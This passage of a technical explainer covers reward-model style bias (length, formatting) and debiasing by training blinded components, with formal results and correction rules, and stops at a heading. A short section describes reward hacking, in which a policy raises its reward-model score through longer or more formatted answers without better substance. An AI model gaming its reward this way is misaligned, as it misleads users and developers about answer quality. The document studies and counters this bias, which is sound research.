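# Blinding part of a reward model or AI judge to separate style from content

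## Why evaluators reward style, and what blinding is meant to do

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Companies that build language models depend on them because training a chatbot takes far more judgments about which answer is better than people can supply. The most common kind is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and learned text metrics score text such as translations. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge when prompted to compare two answers.

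Reward models and AI judges have a well-documented bias toward style, so a long answer with bold type and bullet points can outscore a better short one. Blinding is a family of remedies in which engineers withhold information from one part of the system to keep what the system learns about style separate from what it learns about substance. Researchers developed the idea for tasks such as answering questions about images and later applied it to reward models.

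### How a reward model learns from pairs

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better (sometimes upvotes or another model supply the label instead). The reward model has to produce scores that reproduce those choices. Most reward models do this through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

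P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The short answer correctly explains that plants stop producing chlorophyll as daylight decreases, and other pigments show through. The long answer opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with bold phrases, and credits the colours to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the long, wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the short, correct one.

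Only the gap between the two scores matters, since adding ten points to both would leave the probability unchanged. Here the long answer scores 0.0156 higher, which is the wrong direction. If an annotator had marked the short answer as better, the model would give that label a probability of 0.496, for a loss of 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 for a coin toss. Training on the pair would raise the short answer's score relative to the long one's. Once the short answer led by two points, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss only 0.127, so further training on the pair would change the scores little.

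### How length gets in

The training loss measures how well the model predicts the annotator's choice and has no term for truth, so any feature that helps with the prediction will lower it. Content is the set of predictive features that should decide the score, above all correctness and relevance. A nuisance is a feature that predicts the annotator's choice in the training data but should not decide the score.

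Length is the classic style confound. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often always picking the longer response would match the preference label. It matched 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open questions, 59.6% on Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% on a dialogue set with machine-made labels.

Even small edges like these can lower a reward model's training loss. At the Stack Exchange figure of 59.6%, a model that can register only which of two responses is longer minimizes its loss by giving the longer one a bonus of ln(0.596/0.404), or about 0.39 points. This lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.675. Length is also about the easiest property of a text to compute. If a full reward model kept the same bonus, a short correct answer would have to score more than 0.39 points higher on content to beat a longer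 response.

Reward models can follow length much more closely than their training labels do. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and compared reward with length, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, the dataset where length predicted the label worst. They attribute this to most pairs being hard, which leaves the model with almost no confidence about which answer is better, even at the end of training. The predictions it does make confidently, including the wrong ones, mostly follow length. Balancing the data did not reliably reduce the correlation, which fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 on the dialogue set.

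Evaluators reward formatting in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular training set and found that when only one of two answers used list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On pairs rewritten to differ mainly in structure, preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People liked the structured versions too, so not all of that preference is error. A list often makes an answer easier to use, which makes the unwarranted part of the preference hard to remove from the labels afterwards. Very little data can create such a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list always won, as 0.7% of the training data, raised that to 77.5%.

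### How bad it is in current models

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses in which people had preferred the shorter one. The pairs came from real votes on a chatbot comparison site. In each pair, the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown formatting. The reward models agreed with the human choice 32.8% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

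That test is deliberately hard. It contains only pairs where style favors the wrong response. Some of the votes must also reflect noise or personal taste, so nobody should expect 100%, but random guessing would score 50%.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, gives a cleaner comparison because it holds the substance roughly fixed. It includes short, detailed plain-text and detailed Markdown versions of each correct and incorrect response. On the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect response has the richer style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and it scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

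Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then checked how often five reward models still ranked the correct solution above a wrong one. An older model did so more often when the correct solution was padded, but several newer ones did so less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data against verbosity and had apparently overcorrected. A remedy that assumes long answers are overrated would make those models even worse.

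The evidence on whether language models acting as judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts. That is roughly a tenth of what studies from around 2023 found, but the paper used a single rubric and one measure of length, and it warns against generalising. Bharadwaj and colleagues, using rewritten pairs, found that length was one of the features on which three commercial judges differed most from human preference. Those judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are no longer current.

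### What happens when a model trains against the score

A biased evaluator does more damage when it is used to train a model than when it only grades one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The policy can raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues point out that this usually happens through style because changing the format of an answer is easier than improving the answer.

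When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against an unedited reward model, its average answer grew from 274 words to 331, while its quality, as rated by a separate language model, rose from 4.24 to 4.29 out of ten. Singhal and colleagues had earlier removed the reward model entirely and rewarded the policy only for approaching a longer target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model.

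The obvious fix is to subtract points for length. When Shinoda and colleagues did this with FsfairX, its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 49.8% to 59.6% on the Hard split but fell from 88.4% to 82.4% on the Easy split. A more complex correction, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it, gave 80.1% on Hard and 59.6% on Easy. This reversed the bias, since the model now does better when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

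A penalty can reduce the bias it targets and still cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small Llama model. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped. Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses (the audit distribution) would not have revealed these problems, because they appeared only in the responses the policy produced after training.

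### The blinding procedure

A penalty needs someone to name the nuisance and write down a formula for it. Blinding tries to get a model to learn the nuisance from the data. The basic recipe goes back to Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, who worked on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. Their blinded component got the type of question and no picture, so all it could learn was which answers are typical for which questions. In general the steps are these:

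1. Remove information from the input, for instance by shuffling words, masking a part or adding noise, so that the content goes and the nuisance stays.
2. Train a component on what is left, using the ordinary labels. If the content really has gone, any accuracy above chance must come from the nuisance.
3. Use the component's predictions to correct the main evaluator while it trains. One way is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities together so that the main evaluator gains little by learning what the component already predicts. Another is to give more weight to the examples the component gets wrong.
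4. Discard the component and let the main evaluator score alone.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to reward models in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter main evaluator on clean text together with a blinded 560-million-parameter language model, which received its input with random noise added. They kept only the main evaluator for training the policy.

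With the autumn answers, the first step might be to shuffle the words of each response while keeping the bold marks and paragraph breaks. This removes the explanation of leaf colour, but one response is still several times longer than the other and more heavily formatted. A component trained on thousands of such pairs will predict that the annotator chose the longer one. When that is correct, the prediction already accounts for much of the label, so training puts little pressure on the main evaluator to learn a length bonus of its own. When the annotator chose the shorter response, the main evaluator has to learn some other feature that explains the choice, which with luck is whether the answer is true.

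### Two directions of removal

Every step in that recipe is meant to keep content away from a component that is supposed to learn a nuisance such as length. Engineers shuffle the input, mask it or add noise, and they make the component small on the theory that a weak model picks up only crude patterns. They can also train a separate head (an extra output layer) to predict length directly, without corrupting the input.

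The opposite approach removes the nuisance from the main evaluator itself, so there may be no blinded component and nothing to discard. Fein and colleagues find a direction in the reward model's internal representation that tracks length and project it out. Shinoda and colleagues identify the neurons whose activity rises and falls with features such as length and bold type, fewer than 2% of the total, and hold them at their median values. This reversed the verdict on the autumn pair, with the short answer scoring −3.0625 and the long one −3.1250. *SteerRM* (2026) edits the evaluator with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into more interpretable parts.

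In gradient reversal, a classifier is trained to detect some piece of information, and the network feeding it is trained to remove that information. The method can be applied to the part of a reward model that determines the reward or to a part that doesn't. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to the main evaluator, to remove a spurious property of the prompt from the reward model's representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation in two, lets only one part determine the reward, and uses gradient reversal to remove anything that predicts the reward from the other part. This second use is a harsh form of blinding, because a nuisance also predicts the reward, at least in the training data, and so may be removed along with the content.

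The choice between blinding the evaluator itself and blinding a component trained alongside it matters most when the nuisance feature is sometimes relevant. For example, a recipe with half its steps missing is both short and bad. An evaluator with no access to length may struggle to notice the problem, while one trained alongside a blinded component still receives the full text. Clark and colleagues made much the same argument for their approach, since the biases they cared about involved features essential to the task, which a model could not simply ignore.

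The recipe depends on its first step, removing the content, which can fail in two ways. Semantic leakage is content that the blinded component can still use after the removal. Nuisance loss occurs when the removal is so thorough that it also destroys the nuisance the component was meant to capture.

The shuffled autumn answers would leak content, because the word "hormone" survives any reordering, and a component that associates it with wrong answers has learned something about content. Training then puts less pressure on the main evaluator to learn it. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) call the ideal removal a semantic corruption, meaning one that keeps nothing of the content beyond what the nuisance already carries. They illustrate the other extreme, removing too much, with an image whose every pixel has become random noise, so that neither the animal nor the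 background remains.

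## When removing information isolates the nuisance: the formal conditions

Puli and colleagues also proved that a learner needs some knowledge beyond inputs and labels to tell content from nuisance, and they bounded how much an imperfect removal can distort the training data. Both results concern classifiers in general, so applying them to reward models takes some care.

### The setting

The framework has four variables: the input x, the label y, the content c and the nuisance z. In a preference dataset, x would be a prompt with two responses, y would be which response the annotator chose, c which is better on substance, and z which is longer. Puli and colleagues often use the example of animal photographs, where y is the kind of animal, c is its shape and z is the background.

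They define a nuisance as a feature whose relationship to the label changes from one setting to another. In natural habitats cows mostly stand on grass and penguins on snow, but elsewhere they may not. The shape of a cow goes with the label "cow" everywhere. The settings together form a family of probability distributions, each of the form

p_D(y, z, c, x) = p(y, c) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, c)

where D marks the setting. Only the middle factor has the subscript, so moving to a new setting changes how often the nuisance accompanies each label and leaves everything else alone.

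The formula requires three assumptions. The input must determine the content, even if nobody knows how to compute it. Content and nuisance together must contain all the input's information about the label. Because z depends only on y, content and nuisance must also be independent among examples that share a label.

The ideal training data would come from a distribution in which label and nuisance are independent, which Puli and colleagues write as p_⊥. Among models whose error is the same in every setting, the one fitted to p_⊥ has the lowest error. If the nuisance is annotated, p_⊥ can be obtained by weighting each training example by p(y) / p(y | z). For example, if the longer response wins 60% of the time, pairs where it wins get a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and pairs where the shorter one wins get 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Each kind of pair then makes up half the weighted data, so length no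 longer predicts which response wins.

### Why more labels do not help

Without annotations, no learning algorithm can always work out which feature is the nuisance, however much data it has (Theorem 1). For any algorithm, there is a family of settings where some predictor is right 90% of the time in all of them, yet the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than 50% in another.

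The proof uses two families that look the same during training. In both, the label is a fair coin flip. The content matches the label 90% of the time in every setting, while the nuisance matches it with a probability ρ that varies between settings. The input is these two values side by side. The first family puts the content in the left column and the nuisance in the right, and the second swaps them. When ρ is also 0.9, the training data have the same distribution in both families.

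With two binary columns there are only 16 possible predictors, and Puli and colleagues check them all. In the first family, only the predictor that copies the left column beats 50% both when ρ is 0 and when ρ is 1. In the second family the left column is the nuisance, so the same predictor is always wrong when ρ is 0. Copying the right column fails in the first family for the same reason, and no mixture of the two columns does well throughout either family.

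If the longer response and the more accurate response match the label equally often in a preference dataset, the data alone aren't enough to determine which feature is the nuisance. Engineers need outside information, such as annotations of the nuisance or several datasets in which the nuisance relates differently to the label. Some methods assume that an ordinarily trained model relies on the nuisance. Puli and colleagues propose using knowledge about the content instead. For instance, if engineers know that meaning depends on word order, they can shuffle the words to disrupt the meaning without having to specify the nuisance.

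### What a semantic corruption has to satisfy

Let T(x, δ) be a transformation of the input, where δ is random noise unrelated to any of the other variables. It is a semantic corruption if, in every setting of the family,

T(x, δ) ⊥ c | z

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So once the nuisance is known, the corrupted input provides no further information about the content.

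The definition allows the corrupted input to help somewhat in guessing the content, provided the guess depends entirely on z. For example, if longer responses and better responses both win more often, a longer response is somewhat more likely to be the better one. A corrupted text that shows only length therefore supports a guess slightly better than chance.

The label depends on the input only through c and z, and T(x, δ) carries no information about c beyond what z provides, so T(x, δ) ⊥ y | z. A blinded component trained on the corrupted text therefore cannot predict the label better than a model given the nuisance z directly.

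Pure random noise also satisfies the definition, because it is independent of everything. A second condition, y ⊥ z | T(x, δ), excludes this nuisance loss by requiring the corrupted input to keep all the information the nuisance carries about the label. When this condition holds along with the definition, which excludes semantic leakage, p(y | T) equals p(y | z), and the blinded component is as good as one trained on real annotations.

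### How far off the corrected data can be

No practical removal meets both conditions exactly. Proposition 1 covers the case where engineers weight their training data by p(y) / p(y | T), using the blinded component because they lack z. If p_T is the distribution they end up with, then

‖p_⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ m · ε

The left side adds up the differences in probability over all inputs and labels. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. The two symbols on the right are

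ε² = average of [p(y | T) − p(y | z)]²

m² ≥ average of 1 / p(y | T)²

with both averages over p_⊥ and the noise. So ε is the typical gap between the blinded component's prediction and the prediction that the true nuisance would justify. The other factor, m, is large when the component gives a very low probability to labels that do occur. Those examples receive huge weights, which magnify any error in the prediction. The proof writes the difference between the two weights as a fraction with p(y | T) − p(y | z) on top, then uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to separate m from ε.

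Either failure raises ε. For example, suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time, the response with better content wins 80% of the time, and length and content quality are independent given the winner.

| What the blinded component can see | ε | m | Bound m · ε | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0 | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Length and content | 0.29 | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

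A component that receives no input always predicts 50%. The correct prediction based on length would be 60% or 40%, so the component is always off by 10 percentage points. All the weights equal 1, which leaves the data unchanged, so the evaluator does no better or worse than with ordinary training.

Complete leakage is more harmful. When length and content both favour the winner, the component assigns the winner a probability of 86%, although length alone would give only 60%. The weights then cancel the effect of content as well as that of length, so neither feature predicts the label in the reweighted data.

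Any fixed evaluator's error rates on the original data and under p_⊥ differ by at most half the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.20, the error rates differ by at most ten percentage points. A rule that always picks the longer response reaches this limit, since it is right 60% of the time on the original data and 50% of the time under p_⊥.

Nobody can calculate the bound's ε without nuisance labels, because the definition of ε includes p(y | z). Anyone who has those labels could use them directly instead of blinding. The component's own accuracy isn't enough to determine ε either, since predicting 70% of labels correctly from shuffled text could mean that the nuisance is strong or that content has leaked.

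Puli and colleagues choose how strongly to corrupt the input by checking performance on validation data. For one of their language tasks, they used 1,000 examples from a challenge set designed to expose particular nuisances, so the choice still relied on some knowledge of the nuisance. Length is a partial exception because anyone can count words and compare the component's predictions with those from length alone, but this check covers only nuisances someone has thought to count.

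### Two cases where the removal is exact

Puli and colleagues give two artificial examples in which ε is zero. In the first, the label is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the nuisance is a number z whose average depends on the label in a way that varies between settings. The input contains z three times, with its sign flipped in the position that the label indicates. If z is 2, the input is (−2, 2, 2) for label 1 and (2, 2, −2) for label 3.

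The content is the position of the odd one out, and the corruption shuffles the three numbers at random. A shuffled input such as (2, −2, 2) is equally likely under all three labels, so it contains no information about the content. The numbers still add up to 2, so the nuisance is intact. Shuffling removes exactly the content because the content lies only in the order of the numbers, which does not affect the nuisance.

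In the second example, the label is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, a and b, so it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The nuisance z is a positive number whose distribution depends on the label. The input has two coordinates, both of size z, whose signs show a and b (plus for 1, minus for 0). For example, if a is 1, b is 0 and z is 3, the input is (3, −3) and the label is 1.

Masking the first coordinate leaves (0, −3). The minus sign shows that b is 0, but the label still depends on the hidden coin a. The size of the remaining number gives z exactly. The content here is whether the two signs agree, and one sign alone carries no information about that.

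The result depends on the coins being fair. If a came up 1 nine times out of ten, b alone would predict the label 90% of the time, and the masked input would leak content. Shuffling has a similar weakness with real text. No single number reveals the answer in the three-number example, but in real text a single word such as "hormone" can.

### Whether text quality fits the assumptions

In the formula, the nuisance depends on the label, as the background in a photo depends on the animal. In preference data, however, features of the text cause the label, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* models it that way.

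The formula describes only probabilities, so the direction of cause matters only because it undermines the assumption that content and length are unrelated among examples with the same label. If annotators like both substance and length, a short response that won anyway probably won on substance. Suppose better content gives a response 4-to-1 odds of winning, greater length gives 3-to-2 odds, and the two are unrelated in the responses themselves. The winner then has the better content 76% of the time when it is longer and 84% of the time when it is shorter. This violation is fairly mild, but it arises even in a dataset with no correlation between length and quality.

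The assumption that content and nuisance together account for the label can also fail because annotators want different things. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of technical detail. A reward model could learn to favor jargon for all readers, even though it is only good for those experts.

The same paper tested an extreme version with a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, three reward model designs, including one trained with gradient reversal, all scored just under 55% on prompts of the other kind. Gradient reversal could not make up for the combinations missing from the data.

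Separability is also a matter of degree. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* took responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated labels from a fixed mixture of the two ratings. The experimenters varied how strongly the ratings were correlated in training, then tested on pairs where the two ratings favored different responses. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, close to the full dataset's 0.63, and to 57.8% at 0.9. More data would eventually fix this, since no combination was entirely absent, but it would take a lot when the informative combinations are rare. The paper's example of such a combination is an answer that is both complete and concise.

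### Length is partly content

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two reasons a feature can look spurious. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has no bearing on whether the review is positive, so swapping in another name would not change the label. The word "not" also correlates with certain labels in ways that mislead models, but deleting it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

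Two probabilities distinguish the director's name from the word "not". The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both are low for the director's name. For "not", necessity is high and sufficiency is low, so a good model has to use the word without relying on it alone.

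Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing such features from the internal representation of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy did not change significantly when they removed traces of a meaningless "!!" they had planted in the data, but it dropped sharply on the group of examples they examined when they removed traces of how many words the two sentences share. Word overlap matters in combination with other features, and removing it also removed those combinations.

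Length is partly tied to content, so removing its influence can also remove information about quality. Cutting a full explanation to a third of its length will often remove something the reader needed, though padding a poor explanation won't make it good. Fein and colleagues say that a mere spurious correlation does not explain length bias well, and point to earlier work that splits the effect of length into how desirable a response is and how much information it contains. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but leaves open whether human preference should have zero correlation with length, since users sometimes request longer and more detailed answers.

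Puli and colleagues define a nuisance as a feature whose relationship to the label varies. The right length for a response depends on the task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives an illustrative example in which the reward depends on how far a response is from the ideal conciseness for its task, which differs between summaries and creative writing. Across a mixture of tasks, length would count as a nuisance under this definition, even though annotators are right to consider it in every task.

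Removing length altogether can make a reward model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Bu and co-workers that tested two remedies, balancing length in the training data and giving length its own output head. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

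Fein and colleagues avoid some of this by choosing a narrower target. In their tests on school maths, they require only that length not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. They chose maths because a solution can be compressed or padded and still be correct. In an explanation of why leaves change colour, for example, it is much harder to say which sentences are padding.

### What the identifiability results recover

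A separate line of work tries to prove that a reward model can recover the content directly. A feature is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly weaker condition, in which the learned representation may mix the content features with one another, as long as the mixing is reversible and includes no nuisance features.

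Their first theorem needs a surrogate, an observed variable that stands for the nuisance, such as response length. It assumes that hidden features generate the text through a reversible process. Some of these, the nuisance features, depend on the surrogate, and the rest count as content. The surrogate must also influence the nuisance features enough that any event involving them becomes more or less likely for at least one change in the surrogate's value. Two distinct values of the surrogate can be enough.

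The proof is by contradiction. The learned content must have the same distribution for every value of the surrogate. If the content depended on a nuisance feature at all, the probability of some event would change with the surrogate, and so would the distribution.

The surrogate supplies the outside knowledge that Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues shows is necessary. But the content covered by the guarantee is the largest set of features independent of the surrogate. If the surrogate is length and longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness is not independent of length. The method would then discard completeness as part of the nuisance, which is consistent with the guarantee.

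Ng and colleagues also prove a version that uses several annotators instead of a surrogate. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some subset of the hidden features, and the theorem recovers the features that all annotators share. These are the content only if every annotator uses all the content features and no nuisance is common to all annotators. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a nuisance every annotator rewards cannot be distinguished from content.

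Ordinary preference data seem to fit these conditions poorly. The theorem uses each annotator's numerical reward, but the data record only which response won, and often only one person has judged a given pair. If every annotator favours length, even slightly, length would end up in the recovered content. Longer responses do tend to win, though this doesn't prove that every annotator favours length.

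The experiments test the surrogate version on nuisances that the researchers planted or selected for. On synthetic data, the learned and true content features predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. To test flattery, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." mostly into preferred responses during training, then made the phrase a less reliable sign of preference. The method's worst accuracy was 63%, against 47% for a standard reward model and 49% for random scores. A similar test on shoe reviews gave 60% against 31%. These are real improvements, but the researchers did not test length, which is much harder to separate from content than a stock phrase is.

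*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* contains a related theorem that replaces the surrogate with several environments that differ only in the nuisance. The theorem requires the learned content to have the same distribution in every environment. However, the training objective has no term that compares environments, so it does not enforce this condition directly. The paper also describes recovering true causes from purely observational preference data as an open challenge in general.

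Its most direct evidence comes from maths problems in which the researchers changed only the final answer. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. Maths suits this test because one number can determine whether a response is correct.

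## How the blinded component corrects the evaluator, and what leakage costs

Most of the literature uses one of four rules to turn a blinded component's predictions into a correction to the main evaluator. The rules have nearly the same effect when the task is to choose between two responses, though they look quite different. If information about content leaks into the blinded component, all four remove that information from the main evaluator's judgment.

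### Four correction rules

For a single preference pair, let b be the probability that the blinded component assigns to the response the annotator chose, and let p be the probability that the main evaluator assigns to the same response.

A product of experts multiplies the two and rescales the result:

combined = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)(1 − b))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this combined probability, and training updates only the main evaluator. In a reward model, this means adding the component's score gap to the main evaluator's inside the Bradley-Terry formula during training, as Shen and colleagues did.

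Inverse reweighting multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by 1/b. Up to a constant, these are the weights from Proposition 1 of Puli and colleagues.

A gentler version multiplies the loss by 1 − b, which gives little weight to pairs the component gets confidently right. The debiased focal loss in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) raises that weight to a power, (1 − b)^γ, with γ set to 2.

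The remaining rule is to train the evaluator as usual and subtract the component's score afterwards. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this with a critic, a model that predicts how well a response will turn out. The component is a fitted curve that depends only on length, which is about the simplest blinded component possible. When the experimenters used the corrected score directly as a training reward, the policy's responses grew longer or shorter depending on how much of the curve was subtracted.

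Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, point out that the product of experts and inverse reweighting have the same ideal solution:

main evaluator's probability ∝ probability given the full text / component's probability

The main evaluator ends up with the odds from the full text divided by the odds from the blinded component. If the full text justifies odds of 6 to 1 and length alone justifies 3 to 2, the main evaluator should give 4 to 1. Subtracting scores does the same division on a logarithmic scale, and the 1 − b weight gives the same answer when there are only two options.

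Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 divides the observed preference odds by the component's odds twice. Suppose two responses are equally good and the longer one wins 60% of the time. An evaluator trained to the ideal solution would favour the shorter response 60% of the time, which reverses the bias.

Real training rarely gets that far. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried both of their methods on a fact-checking test designed so that the answer can't be predicted from the claim alone. Debiased focal loss scored 64.0% and the product of experts 66.3%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

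### Deriving the product of experts

Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Let y be the label, z the nuisance, and w everything in the input except the nuisance. Then

p(y | z, w) ∝ p(y | w) · p(z | y, w)

= p(y | w) · p(z | y)

∝ p(y | w) · p(y | z) / p(y)

The first line is Bayes' rule with w held fixed. The second uses the assumption that z and w are independent given the label, so w drops out of the last factor. The third applies Bayes' rule again to write p(z | y) in terms of p(y | z).

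The blinded component supplies p(y | z). For the product to match the data, the main evaluator has to supply p(y | w), the prediction based on everything but the nuisance. Nobody can build an input that contains all of a response except its length, so the main evaluator reads the full text, and the training objective is supposed to push its prediction toward p(y | w). Clark and colleagues ignore the p(y) factor, partly because some of their datasets have balanced labels. In preference data, putting the two responses in random order makes p(y) one half for both labels.

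### When the independence assumption fails

Clark and colleagues designed a test to violate the assumption. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a token to the start of the second sentence and another to its end. In 80% of the training examples, the end token was "0" and the opening token matched the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the end token was "1" and the opening token was random. The main model received both tokens, but the blinded component received only the opening one, so it could not tell when that token was random.

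When the sentence ended in "1", the main model learned to cancel the component's mistaken prediction. It gave the class indicated by the opening token an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with the 33% an unbiased model would have given. Once the component was removed, this correction had nothing to cancel and left the model biased in the opposite direction.

The same could easily happen with preferences. Suppose annotators favour longer responses 60% of the time in general but ignore length on maths questions, and the component cannot see the question. It will predict 60% for the longer response on maths too. To fit the data, the main evaluator must learn to give the longer maths answer a probability of 40% when the two answers are equally good, and it will still apply that penalty when it is used.

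The learned mixin addresses this by raising the component's probabilities to a power g(x) that the main model chooses for each example. In the same test, the model learned to set g to 0.00 when the opening token was random and to about 1.91 otherwise. The class indicated by a random token then got 34.5%, close to the right figure. Accuracy on test data with randomized opening tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained without the bias.

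The extra freedom also lets the model set g near zero everywhere and learn the nuisance itself. This happened on a reading-comprehension test with planted distractor sentences, where g averaged 0.13 and the method did no better than ordinary training. Adding a penalty that keeps the component influential raised average g to 5.16 and the score from 42.3 to 51.8. Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on the test set, so the gain is probably overstated.

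### What leakage does to training

In a product of experts, the gradient on the score gap has size 1 − the combined probability of the correct label, so it shrinks as that probability rises. If the main evaluator is undecided about a pair (p = 0.5), its gradient in ordinary training would be 0.5. If the blinded component gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the gradient drops to 0.1.

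The table compares the rules for an undecided main evaluator. The inverse weights are scaled so that a component at 50% changes nothing.

| Component's probability for the right label | Product of experts | Inverse weight | Weight 1 − b | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

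Debiased focal loss trains the evaluator 81 times as strongly on a pair the blinded component gets badly wrong as on one it gets confidently right. The ratio is nine for the other rules.

None of the rules depends on where the 0.9 came from. If it came from length, the smaller gradient is what the method is meant to produce. But if it came from the word "hormone" in the shuffled autumn answer, the main evaluator gets only a fifth of the usual gradient for learning that no such hormone exists.

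Training for longer does not solve this, because leakage also changes the main evaluator's final confidence. Suppose the full text justifies 95% confidence in the right response, based entirely on content, and the blinded component already reaches 90% from leaked content. Dividing odds of 19 to 1 by odds of 9 to 1 leaves about 2 to 1, so the main evaluator stops at 68%. If the component had captured all the content, the main evaluator would have stopped at 50%.

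Inverse reweighting has the same result. Suppose the response with better content wins in 80 of 100 pairs, and the blinded component perfectly identifies which response has better content. The 80 pairs each get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the other 20 each get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 50, even though some of the 20 pairs where the worse response won are surely annotator mistakes. Better content wins exactly half the time in the weighted data, so training no longer rewards the main evaluator for preferring it.

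Leakage can even make an evaluator choose the wrong response. Xiong and colleagues prove that, when there are two labels, the correction overturns the full-text verdict exactly when the component gives that verdict a higher probability than the full text does. This is often desirable. If length alone suggests 60% for the longer response and the full text only 55%, the content must favour the shorter one. But if the correct response gets 80% from the full text and 90% from an overconfident component that relies on leaked content, the correction lowers it to 31%.

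Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found a milder version of this in image classification. Their component received whole images, and they relied on its training loss to make it learn mainly the bias. About 1% of the training images didn't fit the bias, and the component learned some content from them. It gave these images less extra weight than a component trained on explicit bias labels did, and the main model performed worse. To fix this, they briefly trained several models, discarded the images that most of these models failed to classify confidently, and trained the component on the rest.

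### Removing too much is usually the safer mistake

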